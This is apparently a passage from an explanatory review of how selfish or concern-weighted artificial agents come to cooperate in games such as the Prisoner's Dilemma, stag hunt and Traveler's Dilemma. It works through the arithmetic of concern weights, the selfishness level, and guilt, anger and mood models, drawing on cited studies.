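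Their agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a game. Such a network can adapt to its partner within a game while its internal settings stay fixed, and this is called in-context learning. Training changes the settings more slowly, over many games. The same agent can therefore be a quick learner that others try to shape, and can also learn through training to shape them.

Each agent played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, half against another learning agent and half against simple partners with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced. The researchers ran two training methods from 10 random starting points each, one ordinary and one in which the agent also predicts how the game will continue. The agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

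When Weis and colleagues repeated the training without the simple partners, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they kept the simple partners but told the agents whom they were playing. Without varied, unidentified partners, an agent has little reason to learn to work out its partner's strategy during a game.

They also tested each step of the explanation separately. An agent trained only on the simple partners learned to find the best reply to each of them within a game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned to extort it. Two extorters trained against each other moved towards cooperation, but with the ordinary training method this was unstable, and some pairs later went back to defecting.

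### Similar agents and readable code

All of these methods work only if the interaction lasts long enough for one agent to respond to the other. Software agents might also cooperate in a single encounter, because two of them can be copies of the same program. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of different people using copies of one program to act for them.

Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability q. A can then expect 3q from cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, from defecting. Cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

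Philosophers have long disputed whether A should reason like this. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, which here means cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. It recommends defecting, because A's choice does not cause B's. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the philosophical debate offers little guidance on building agents that reason evidentially, and that one common kind of Q-learner behaves more like a causal reasoner.

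If the agents can read each other's code, the link between their choices no longer depends on this dispute. Two owners might each submit a program that reads the other's code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, both get 3, and an owner who switches to anything else gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium even though the game happens only once. But it is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their code differs by one character.

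A more robust program cooperates outright with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the others copy it. A program that always defects would get 5 against it 1 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.04.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the rational players in this setup are the owners who choose the programs. The theory does not explain how an agent would learn to behave this way by itself. The owners also need assurance that the code they read is the code that will run, and someone may have to provide that assurance, as with contracts.

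### When selfish foresight looks like altruism

If selfish agents cooperate, an observer may be unable to tell them from agents that care about each other. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) showed this mathematically in *Game Theory of Mind*. They studied the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a less valuable rabbit alone. It is an assurance game, meaning that hunting the stag is best if the other hunter does too.

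The hunters differ in how deeply they reason about each other. A first-order hunter ignores the other's goals. A second-order hunter assumes that the other is first-order, and so on. In the simulations, pairs of low-order hunters went for the rabbit and pairs of high-order hunters went for the stag.

Yoshida and colleagues then asked what utility would make a hunter that ignores the other's goals behave just like a sophisticated one. For each position in the game, the answer is

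utility = material payoff + (expected future value if the partner pursues its goals − expected future value if the partner moves aimlessly)

Suppose a hunter in some position can expect 18 if its partner is pursuing its own goals and 12 if the partner is wandering aimlessly. The simple hunter then needs an extra 6 units of utility for being there. These additions make positions that are good for the partner attractive in themselves, as they would be to an altruist. At equilibrium, the simple hunter with this utility makes the same choices as the sophisticated selfish one.

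We therefore cannot tell from cooperation alone which kind of agent produced it. Yoshida and colleagues suggest watching how agents behave before they reach equilibrium. A sophisticated agent changes its strategy as it learns about its partner, while their simple altruist does not. They had six people play a stag hunt with two computer partners, one that mostly went for rabbits and one that pursued the stag. A model in which players infer their partner's strategy fitted the people's moves better than a model in which they do not.

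This test detects inference but does not establish selfishness, since an agent could both care about its partner and adapt to it. A better way to separate the second and third positions is to remove the selfish reasons for cooperating. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with an unrelated partner whose code is hidden, a selfish agent defects however deeply it reasons, while an agent that cares enough about its partner cooperates. The equivalence does not extend to that case because it relies on a game that already has a cooperative equilibrium, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of agent may behave differently in more competitive games.

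### Whether better reasoning is enough

The cooperation in these studies depends on conditions that the researchers chose, though not all of these are ad hoc. Agents in the real world meet varied partners, which is a good reason to train them on a mixture. Equal learning rates are harder to justify for agents that different companies have built, but learning rates do not always matter so much. The agent that Lee and colleagues trained still shaped a naive learner that learned faster than any it had met in training.

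The mixture of training opponents can determine the result. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners scored 0.005 against copies of themselves, on a scale where 0 is the worst self-play score in the tournament and 1 is the best. A version that had also trained against other learners like itself scored 1.028. A designer who picks the second mixture because it produces cooperation is doing much the same as one who adds a bonus for cooperating.

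Selfish agents that knew or understood more might cooperate less, which is a problem for the view that they fail to cooperate because they reason badly. Every game in Weis and colleagues' experiment lasted exactly 100 rounds, which they say is close enough to endless play for networks as small as theirs. A more capable selfish agent could reason backwards from the known last round and defect throughout. The agents in the experiment also stopped cooperating when they were given more information about their partners.

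Even when shaping works, it leads to mutual cooperation only between agents that can put pressure on each other. The naive learner that faced Lee and colleagues' agent ended up cooperating almost all the time. At the rates they report, it earned about 0.6 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have earned under mutual defection, while the agent that had taught it to cooperate earned about 4.4.

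## The third position: put concern for others into the utility function

A selfish agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once with a stranger, with no contract and no access to the stranger's code, defects however well it reasons. The third position is therefore to change what the agent maximises. The environment's rewards are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the agent's utility now also includes the other agent's reward. If that reward has enough weight, the agent cooperates by maximising its own utility, without needing later rounds, an enforcer or access to its partner's code.

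### How much concern is enough

The simplest utility of this kind is a weighted average:

utility = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × other's payoff

The concern weight λ is 0 for a selfish agent, 0.5 for one that values both payoffs equally, and 1 for one that values only the other agent's. Psychologists measure a similar trait in people, which they call social value orientation. *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri, 2023) describes the usual way of building it into simulated agents, the "ring model". The model represents an agent's orientation as a point on a circle whose axes are the agent's preferences for its own reward and for the other's reward. The circle also includes competitive agents, which want the other to get less.

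The table gives agent A's utility in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

| Outcome | Material payoffs (A, B) | A's utility | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | 5λ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 − 5λ | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If B defects, A does better by cooperating when 5λ is more than 1, so λ must be above 0.2. If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 3 is more than 5 − 5λ, so λ must be above 0.4.

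A needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because defecting against a defector gains A only 1 point while B loses 4, and defecting against a cooperator gains A 2 points while B loses 3. The threshold is A's gain divided by the sum of A's gain and B's loss, which is 1/5 against a defector and 2/5 against a cooperator. B's points count the same in the formula whether B earned them by cooperating or by exploiting A.

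When λ is below 0.2, A defects whatever B does, just as a selfish agent would. Between 0.2 and 0.4, A does best by doing the opposite of B. Two such agents have three equilibria: one in which A exploits B, one in which B exploits A, and one in which each cooperates with probability 5λ − 1. With λ = 0.3, agents in the third equilibrium cooperate half the time and earn 2.25 points each on average, which is more than they would earn from mutual defection but less than from mutual cooperation. Above 0.4, cooperation is dominant, so the dilemma disappears.

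If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating is better for A by

5λ − 1 − p

For a selfish agent, this is the loss of 1 + p found earlier. Concern raises the value of cooperating relative to defecting by 5λ, whatever A believes about B, so an agent with λ above 0.4 can cooperate without predicting B's move.

Raising the concern weight λ above 0.4 doesn't change the agent's choice in this game, but it eventually changes which outcome the agent likes best. At λ = 0.6, the agent values being exploited at 5 × 0.6 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation, and above 0.6 it prefers being exploited.

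### Dislike of unequal outcomes

An agent might instead care about how its payoff compares with the other's. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed this kind of utility in 1999 to explain why people often give up money to avoid an unfair result. For two agents it can be written as

utility = own payoff − a × (amount by which the agent is ahead) − b × (amount by which it is behind)

where a and b are not negative, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equal outcomes, so they are still worth 3 and 1. Exploiting a cooperator puts the agent 5 points ahead and is worth 5 − 5a. Being exploited puts it 5 points behind and is worth −5b.

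Against a cooperator, the agent does at least as well by cooperating when a is 0.4 or more. Against a defector, it gets −5b by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it always defects. Two agents with a above 0.4 are therefore in an assurance game, like the hunters choosing between the stag and the rabbit. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but mutual defection still is as well.

The value 0.4 appears again because the two motives are the same when the agent is ahead. Its utility is then (1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff, which is concern with weight a. When the agent is behind, its utility falls as the other's payoff rises, as if its concern weight were −b.

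Disliking being behind keeps the agent from giving points to a defector, but it also makes cooperation harder to start. With a and b both at 0.5, the agent cooperates only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that the other will. If b is 1, it must be more than 92 per cent sure. An agent with a concern weight of 0.5 would cooperate in either case, even with a known defector. Researchers have since given inequity aversion to learning agents in larger simulated worlds, where agents get ahead or fall behind over many moves.

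### The selfishness level of a game

The threshold of 0.4 applies to one set of payoffs. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) show how to calculate the concern other games require by adding to each player's payoff a multiple k of all players' total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest k at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes an equilibrium.

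In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. It is worth 3 + 6k to each agent, while defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 + 5k. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when k is at least 2. A quicker way to find this threshold is to divide the 2 points the defector gains by the 1 point the total loses.

An agent that adds twice the players' total payoff to its own payoff counts its own points three times and the other's twice. Dividing these weights by five gives 0.6 and 0.4, so a selfishness level of 2 corresponds to λ = 0.4. In general, for two players, λ = k/(1 + 2k).

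Players need less concern for each other in some games. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or let the payoffs grow. In Apt and Schäfer's six-step version, selfish players who reason backwards stop at once and get 1 and 0, although they would get 6 and 5 if neither ever stopped. The hardest choice is at the last step, where the second player can stop and get 6 instead of 5, leaving the first with 4 instead of 6. The game's selfishness level is 1, or λ = 1/3, and players with that much concern can continue to the end in equilibrium.

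Adding players can make cooperation easier or harder. If each cooperator gives up a fixed amount to give every other player a fixed benefit, the selfishness level falls as the group grows, because more players benefit from the same sacrifice. The level rises with group size in a public goods game like the one in CoopEval, where the pool grows by half before the players split it equally. With three players, a player who contributes 1 point loses a net 0.5 and raises the group's total payoff by 0.5, so the level is 1. With six, the contributor loses 0.75 for the same increase in the total, so the level is 1.5.

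For some games the selfishness level is infinite. In one such game, each player takes a fraction of a shared resource, and every unit is worth less the more they take altogether. With two players, the total payoff is highest when each takes a quarter. If one of them takes 0.05 more, it gains 0.01 and reduces the total payoff by 0.0025, a ratio of 4. If it takes only 0.01 more, the ratio is 24. The ratio grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, so no finite k makes every increase unprofitable.

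This is less serious than it sounds, because the players are tempted to overuse the resource only slightly. Solving the same game for its equilibrium shows that selfish players together take two-thirds of the resource and get 89 per cent of the best possible total. With k = 2, they take about 55 per cent and get 99 per cent of the best total. A selfishness level specifies what a perfect result requires, but a designer may be satisfied with a good one.

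A more serious limitation is that the measure requires only *some* equilibrium to be a best outcome, so worse equilibria may remain. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be a best outcome, but found that the measure would then often be infinite, even in trivial games. If two players get 1 each when both choose A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium however much they care about each other, because neither can improve the result alone.

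### A service as good as its weaker part

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which this limitation matters. Two agents together provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its own part from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service is the lower of the two numbers, and each agent receives that number as a payoff. The agent that chose the lower number also receives a bonus of 4, which the two split if they chose the same number.

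If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other gets 6. The other agent can then gain by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each. So two agents that want almost the same thing end up with the worst possible service. This is the Traveler's Dilemma, which language models played in CoopEval with prices instead of qualities.

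Now suppose both agents have a concern weight λ. If they start from equal qualities, an agent that goes one step lower gains 1 and the other loses 3, so it will not do this if λ is above 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Going further down gains it nothing and makes the other lose even more. Apt and Schäfer's formula gives the same result, since this game's selfishness level of 0.5 converts to λ = 0.25.

This stops agents that offer high quality from undercutting each other, but it does not help agents that already offer low quality. Suppose both offer quality 0 and one raises its quality to 7. The service's quality stays at 0 because the weaker part determines it. The agent that raised its quality loses its half of the bonus, 2 points, to the other agent. It will do this only if it cares more about the other's points than its own, so λ must be above 0.5. When λ is between 0.25 and 0.5, every pair of equal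 qualities is an equilibrium, from 0 and 0 up to 7 and 7.

When λ is above 0.5, each agent wants the other to have the bonus and keeps raising its own quality to give the bonus away, until both reach 7. This produces good service, though for an odd reason. With moderate concern, agents could reach 7 by agreeing to raise their quality together, since neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

The threshold of 0.25 also depends on the size of the steps in which agents can change quality. With steps of size h and a bonus of 4, the threshold is 1/2 − h/4. If the agents could change quality by 0.1 instead of 1, they would need λ above 0.475 to stop undercutting. A small step down harms the whole service very little and still wins the bonus, so agents with finer choices need almost as much concern for the other agent as for themselves.

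### Measuring the weight in games with many steps

Designers cannot read such thresholds from a payoff table when cooperation takes hundreds of moves. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, took a first step towards extending the selfishness level to Markov games, in which the agents' actions change the state of a simulated world. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the required weight by experiment.

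Willis and colleagues have each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. They define the self-interest level as the largest s at which the agents still cooperate fully. With two agents, s is 1 − λ, so the self-interest level of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game is 0.6.

The researchers first trained agents to maximise their own rewards, which usually made them selfish. They then lowered s in stages and kept training, so the agents had to unlearn their selfish habits. They repeated this from five random starting points and looked for the largest s at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured.

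They used examples of two types of dilemma that *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes. In a commons dilemma, agents are tempted to use up a shared resource. In a public goods dilemma, they are tempted to let others provide a resource that everyone can use.

Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some are left in the patch. When the agents kept 33 per cent of their own rewards, the group collected 295 on average, and when they kept 29 per cent, it collected 540. Clean Up is a public goods dilemma in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Agents in this game could keep only 25 per cent of their own rewards. Before agents exchanged rewards, three of them cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of the three cleaned full-time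 and picked no apples, and its rewards came from its share of what the others picked.

An agent that keeps 29 or 25 per cent of its reward still favours itself over any other agent, because it divides the rest among six others. At the estimated levels, it counts each other agent's apple at 40 per cent of its own in Commons Harvest and at half in Clean Up. In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma with λ = 0.4, the corresponding figure is two-thirds. The agents did not have to value everybody equally, and in further training runs they did best when they kept more than an equal share. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when its reward depends noticeably on its own actions.

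In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward everyone. Eating either kind makes more of it grow. This turned out not to be a social dilemma, because eating the shared kind is in each agent's own interest, although the benefits come much later. Agents that trained in a full group from the start failed to discover this, ate almost only the selfish kind and earned little. When the researchers instead added agents to the group one at a time, the agents did discover it, and exchanging rewards brought no further improvement. Better learning, the remedy proposed by the second position, was therefore enough here without concern for others.

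Reward exchange resembles a contract more than a motive, because it moves real payoffs between agents. A learner that maximises the reward it receives would behave the same if the formula were part of its own utility function, so the estimates should apply to motives as well. But with only an inner motive, the full-time cleaner would be much worse off materially. It would have high utility but no apples, whereas under the exchange it receives part of every apple. *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a general self-interest level, which can be used to find more efficient exchanges.

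### Concern and prediction in the same agent

The second and third positions differ on whether selfish agents need better models of their partners or different motives. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents whose partner models and motives they could vary separately, and had them play the 5, 3, 1, 0 game repeatedly.

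Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In Albarracin and colleagues' model, this quantity is low when the agent expects an action to bring high payoffs or teach it something about its partner. They calculate one value from the agent's own expected payoff and another from its partner's, and combine them with weights 1 − λ and λ. Apart from the value of learning, this is the weighted average used above.

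A separate part of the agent predicts the partner's next move. The simpler version estimates which move would give the partner the most reward, given what the agent has done so far. The fuller version also learns about the partner from experience. It tracks many hypotheses about how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how much it reciprocates, how consistently it acts and how much it cares about the agent, and gives more weight to those that predicted the partner's moves well.

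The agents do not always take the better action. In the version that Albarracin and colleagues analyse mathematically, they cooperate with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4x)) when cooperating is better by x. Cooperation is 88 per cent likely at an advantage of 0.5 and 50 per cent likely at an advantage of 0. It should therefore rise steeply around the threshold instead of jumping from none to all.

The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same concern weight, averaged over 20 runs of 100 rounds.

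| λ of both agents | No learning about the partner | Learning about the partner | Learning, and one agent plans three rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the agents learned, mutual cooperation passed 50 per cent near λ = 0.40 and 80 per cent by λ = 0.50, close to the algebraic prediction. A stray defection had been enough to end cooperation between the simple Q-learners, but pairs with a weight of 0.7 quickly returned to cooperation after one. An agent with that much concern prefers to cooperate even when it expects its partner to defect, so it does not retaliate.

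When the partners' weights differ, the results depend on what the agent expects its partner to do. With a partner at 0.7 and no learning, an agent with a weight of 0.2 reached mutual cooperation in 49 per cent of rounds in one of the paper's analyses and in 1.8 per cent in another. The choice rule can produce both figures, because the weight at which an agent is indifferent is 0.2 if it expects defection and 0.4 if it expects cooperation. At λ = 0.2, an agent that expects defection therefore cooperates half the time, while one that expects cooperation loses 1 by cooperating and does so 1.8 per cent of the time. The two analyses thus seem to have used different predictions of the partner.

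Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent to separate the effect of prediction from that of concern. Two kinds were selfish, and only one of these learned about its partner. The third kind learned about its partner and had a concern weight of 0.6. Pairs of selfish agents never cooperated, whether or not they learned about their partners, while pairs of the third kind cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

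This shows that predicting a partner is not the same as caring about it, but it is weak evidence against the second position. The agents in this comparison looked only one round ahead. Over one round, a selfish agent loses 1 + p by cooperating, whatever it predicts, so even perfect prediction could not have made it cooperate. The second position relies on agents that look further ahead and can see that their partner will respond.

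The same paper has evidence that this works. Agents with a concern weight of 0.3 played against tit for tat and cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when they looked one round ahead and 95 per cent when they looked two rounds ahead. Their average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. In pairs with equal weights, agents that looked further ahead cooperated slightly less near the threshold (last column of the table). Their partners hardly responded to their last move, so cooperating now did little to bring cooperation later.

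Albarracin and colleagues report these planning tests only for agents with some concern for others, but a selfish agent that looks two rounds ahead should also cooperate with tit for tat, because defecting gains it less now than it loses in the next round. Foresight can therefore be enough for cooperation when partners respond to the agent's moves, while concern determines whether it cooperates with partners that do not.

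Some partners that do not respond always defect. When an agent with a weight of 0.6 met a selfish one, it cooperated while the other defected, and it earned 4.99 points less per round. In another test, an agent with the same weight learned to predict the moves of a partner that always defected almost perfectly, but it kept cooperating and earned nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round.

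The agent's choice is correct by its own standard, because being exploited gives it a utility of 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation, while defecting too would give it 1. Its low material payoff would matter in any population where agents that earn little are replaced. Albarracin and colleagues propose letting the weight λ change with experience, so that an agent could withdraw its concern from a partner that does not return it, but λ stays fixed in their model.

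## The third position, continued: emotions as inner states that shift choices

A fixed concern weight stays the same whatever the partner does, but human concern changes with events. People feel guilty after cheating somebody, angry after somebody cheats them, and grateful for help. These feelings affect what they do next and then wear off.

An artificial agent can imitate an emotion with a stored number. An event such as a defection raises the number, which affects the agent's next choice and falls with time or once the agent has acted on it. How the agent treats its partner then depends on what has happened between them, even though its program stays the same.

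### Guilt in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game

Guilt is the easiest emotion to add to the payoff table, because it subtracts a penalty from the agent's utility when the agent defects. The table gives agent A's utility for two kinds of guilt, with a penalty of 3.

| Outcome | A's material payoff | Guilt only after defecting on a cooperator | Guilt after any defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
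| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | −2 |

With either kind, the cost must exceed the 2 points that A gains by exploiting a cooperator.

If both agents feel guilty only after defecting on a cooperator, a guilt penalty above 2 turns the game into an assurance game. With a penalty of 3, for example, A prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (3 against 2) and to defect against a defector (1 against 0). With a penalty of g, A cooperates if it thinks the chance that B will cooperate is above 1/(g − 1). This threshold is 67 per cent for a penalty of 2.5, 50 per cent for 3 and 25 per cent for 5. A never cooperates with a partner it knows will defect, however large the penalty.

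If guilt lowers A's payoff by more than 2 whenever A defects, cooperation is dominant for A. A contract that fines defectors changes the payoffs in the same way, but guilt doesn't require anyone to detect the defection, because A knows its own move. However, A also feels guilty when it defects to defend itself, so a defector can exploit it in every round.

In a single round, the first kind of guilt is equivalent to Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of being ahead. A guilt penalty of 3 gives the same utilities as a = 0.6 and b = 0 in their formula. The two differ over several rounds. The table assumes that A foresees its guilt and avoids it, but an agent that does not foresee it will defect, feel guilty, and only then change its behaviour.

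### Guilt in human players

In an experiment published in 2003, Ketelaar and Au tested whether guilt changes people's choices. As described in *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour* (Kjell and Thompson, 2013), people played 40 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, wrote about either something they felt guilty about or a normal day, and then played 40 more. Writing about guilt made previously uncooperative players cooperate more, but only for the first 10 rounds afterwards. It had no such effect on players who had been cooperative from the start.

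Guilt and concern together would produce this pattern. If A already gives B's payoff a weight of λ, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5λ − g, so A prefers to cooperate only if the guilt penalty g is above 2 − 5λ. That threshold is 2 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent with λ = 0.2. An agent with λ above 0.4 cooperates even without guilt.

Kjell and Thompson's own experiment gave less support to the idea that guilt increases cooperation. They had 95 students write about guilt, joy or their daily routine, and then play 10 rounds against a tit-for-tat program that the students took for a person. The emotions had no significant effect on cooperation over the 10 rounds, though there were signs of an effect in the first round. The students' prior orientation, measured by how they would divide points with a stranger, did have a significant effect.

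The students who wrote about guilt had mostly let down friends, relatives or partners, and cooperating with a stranger does not repair that. *Guilty Feelings, Targeted Actions* (Cryder, Springer and Morewedge, 2012) describes guilt as serving to correct a specific offence, rather than as a general urge to do good. This fits Ketelaar and Au's second study, where the guilt came from the players' own failure to cooperate in the game and still increased their cooperation a week later. A designer who copied human guilt would therefore attach it to a particular offence.

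### When guilt spreads through a population

Guilt lowers an agent's payoff, so agents that feel it might lose out to agents that don't. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) studies when guilt can spread despite this disadvantage. In its model, each agent has a guilt level that rises by 1 whenever it defects, and a threshold at which it must give up some payoff to bring the level down again. The paper considers only a threshold of zero, where one defection is enough, and a threshold of infinity, where the agent never feels guilty. The lost payoff counts against the agent's success, so it is a material loss as well as a loss of utility.

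They also distinguish two kinds of guilt. Non-social guilt follows from the agent's own defection alone. Social guilt also depends on the partner, because the agent first checks whether the partner feels guilty about its own defections and feels nothing if it does not. Checking has a cost of its own. This gives six strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Strategy | What it does |
|---|---|
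| Unemotional cooperator | always cooperates |
| Unemotional defector | always defects and never feels guilty |
| Unrepentant, non-social | feels guilty after defecting, but keeps defecting |
| Repentant, non-social | defects once, feels guilty, then cooperates |
| Unrepentant, social | feels guilty if its partner does, but keeps defecting |
| Repentant, social | defects once and, if its partner feels guilty, feels guilty too and then cooperates |

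To compare two strategies, Cimpeanu and colleagues ask which earns more when half the population uses each. Their formulas also apply to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. Over 10 rounds, the repentant social strategy beats all three kinds of persistent defector when the guilt cost is in these ranges:

| Cost of checking | Guilt cost at which repentant social guilt wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 to 12.5 |
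| 1 | 1.61 to 7 |
| 1.5 | none |

The lower limit comes from the unrepentant agents. They feel guilty, so a partner that checks them for guilt cooperates, and they exploit it. Guilt reduces their payoff in every round, while it reduces a repentant agent's payoff only once. The reduction therefore has to be larger than what an agent gains by defecting, which is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, or 1.5 on average.

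The upper limit on points lost to guilt and checking comes from comparing repentant agents with unemotional defectors, which lose none. After the first round, two repentant agents earn 2 points more per round than two defectors, or 18 points over the remaining nine rounds. Guilt and checking together must take away less than this.

Repentant agents that do not check lose no points to checking, so they do better than those that check. But they are easy to exploit. An unemotional defector earns 1 point against one of them in the first round and 5 in each of the next nine, an average of 4.6. The population can therefore cycle. Agents with non-social guilt replace those with social guilt, defectors replace the agents with non-social guilt, and agents with social guilt, which are safe from unemotional defectors, then replace the defectors.

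Cimpeanu and colleagues then simulated populations in which agents tended to copy those that earned more. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by either 2 or 4. In a well-mixed population of 100, where any agent could meet any other, social guilt spread when checking reduced payoffs only slightly. It was most common when guilt reduced an agent's payoff by about 1, as much as cooperating did. If guilt reduced it much less, unrepentant agents took over. If guilt reduced it much more, unconditional cooperators, which never have anything to feel guilty about, displaced the repentant agents, and defectors then exploited these cooperators. Non-social guilt never became established.

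Guilt did better when agents met only their neighbours. Each of 900 agents on a square grid had four neighbours. With a benefit of 2 and a checking cost of 0.1 or less, social guilt dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8. Some non-social guilt also survived, because agents that felt it clustered with other cooperative agents and met fewer defectors. Non-social guilt did best in a network of 1,000 agents where a few had many connections. With a benefit of 4, it was common there at all the costs tested.

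The networks probably explain some of the cooperation, since they can sustain it without any emotion. On the grid, unconditional cooperators often dominated when the benefit was 4. The model also leaves out two likely difficulties. Its agents never defect by mistake, and none of the six strategies can fake guilt. An agent that displayed guilt without losing any payoff for it would get the same benefit as the unrepentant agents and avoid the losses that keep them in check.

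### Gratitude and anger

Unlike guilt, which responds to an agent's own actions, gratitude and anger respond to its partner's. *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation* (Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2012) gave agents both emotions and had them play the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. An agent's anger rises by 1 each time its partner defects, and its gratitude rises by 1 each time its partner cooperates. The agent ignores its payoffs and switches from cooperation to defection when its anger reaches a threshold, and from defection to cooperation when its gratitude does.

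Each threshold can be 1, 2 or 3, which gives nine characters. The researchers matched them with six opponents for 200 rounds at a time. The table compares two characters that start by cooperating and have a gratitude threshold of 1. The first gets angry after one defection and the second after three. Each cell shows the emotional agent's average score, followed by its opponent's.

| Opponent | Angry after one defection | Angry after three defections |
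|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 600, 600 | 600, 600 |
| Tit for tat | 600, 600 | 600, 600 |
| Always defects | 199, 204 | 197, 212 |
| Moves at random | 449, 451 | 372, 630 |
| Tester (probes for weakness, then adapts) | 533, 533 | 443, 668 |
| Joss (tit for tat with occasional random defections) | 228, 233 | 449, 523 |

The tolerant character produced the highest joint score of all nine, 5,896 points over the six matches, compared with 5,231 for the quick-tempered one. Tolerance usually lowered the agent's own score. Against the tester, for example, it lost 90 points while its opponent gained 135. But against Joss, tolerance nearly doubled the agent's own score, because overlooking the first two defections avoids the long series of reprisals that a single stray defection causes when both agents retaliate immediately. Over all six matches, the tolerant agent earned slightly more for itself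 than the quick-tempered one, 2,662 points compared with 2,609, but only because of the match with Joss.

In *Stability of Cooperation in Societies of Emotional and Moody Agents*, Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues asked whether such agents could resist invaders. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once most of the population uses it, no rare newcomer can do better. They tested the emotional agents against an invader called the Oracle, which knows everybody else's move in advance, cooperates with other Oracles and defects against all emotional agents.

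Emotional agents that start by cooperating earn 3 a round with each other. An Oracle earns 5 a round from each of them at first, but once the agent's anger reaches its threshold, both defect from then on and earn 1. Suppose a share ε of the population are new Oracles that nobody has yet learned to distrust. In Collenette and colleagues' calculation, an Oracle averages 5ε + 1(1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε, against emotional agents, which is less than 3 if ε is below one half. The emotional agents are therefore safe if they meet often enough to identify the Oracles before the population next reproduces. Emotional agents that start by defecting are not safe, because they never start cooperating, even with each other.

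Collenette and colleagues conclude that no other strategy can invade either, since none reduces the emotional agents' payoff further. But the most dangerous invader is the one that earns the most for itself, and it may not be the one that lowers the emotional agents' payoff the most. Consider an invader that faces the tolerant character from the table. It defects three times and earns 15, then cooperates once, which earns it 0 but triggers the agent's gratitude, and starts again. It averages 3.75 a round, more than the 3 that the emotional agents earn among themselves. Collenette and colleagues consider this pattern but calculate only the victim's payoff, which is 1.25 a round, compared with 1 against a defecting Oracle. Against an agent that gets angry after one defection, the same approach earns the invader only 2.5 a round. The character that was best for the group is therefore the easiest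 to exploit, and the proof of stability covers the Oracle but not every invader.

### Mood

An emotion in these models concerns one partner, whereas a mood affects how an agent treats everybody. Collenette and colleagues also studied "moody" agents, which have gratitude and anger together with a mood between 0 and 100. Above 90 the agent always cooperates, and below 10 it always defects. After each encounter the agent updates its mood:

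new mood = old mood + (latest payoff − own average payoff) + own average payoff − w × (gap between the two agents' average payoffs)

The weight w is (100 − old mood)/100, so an agent in a low mood minds inequality more.

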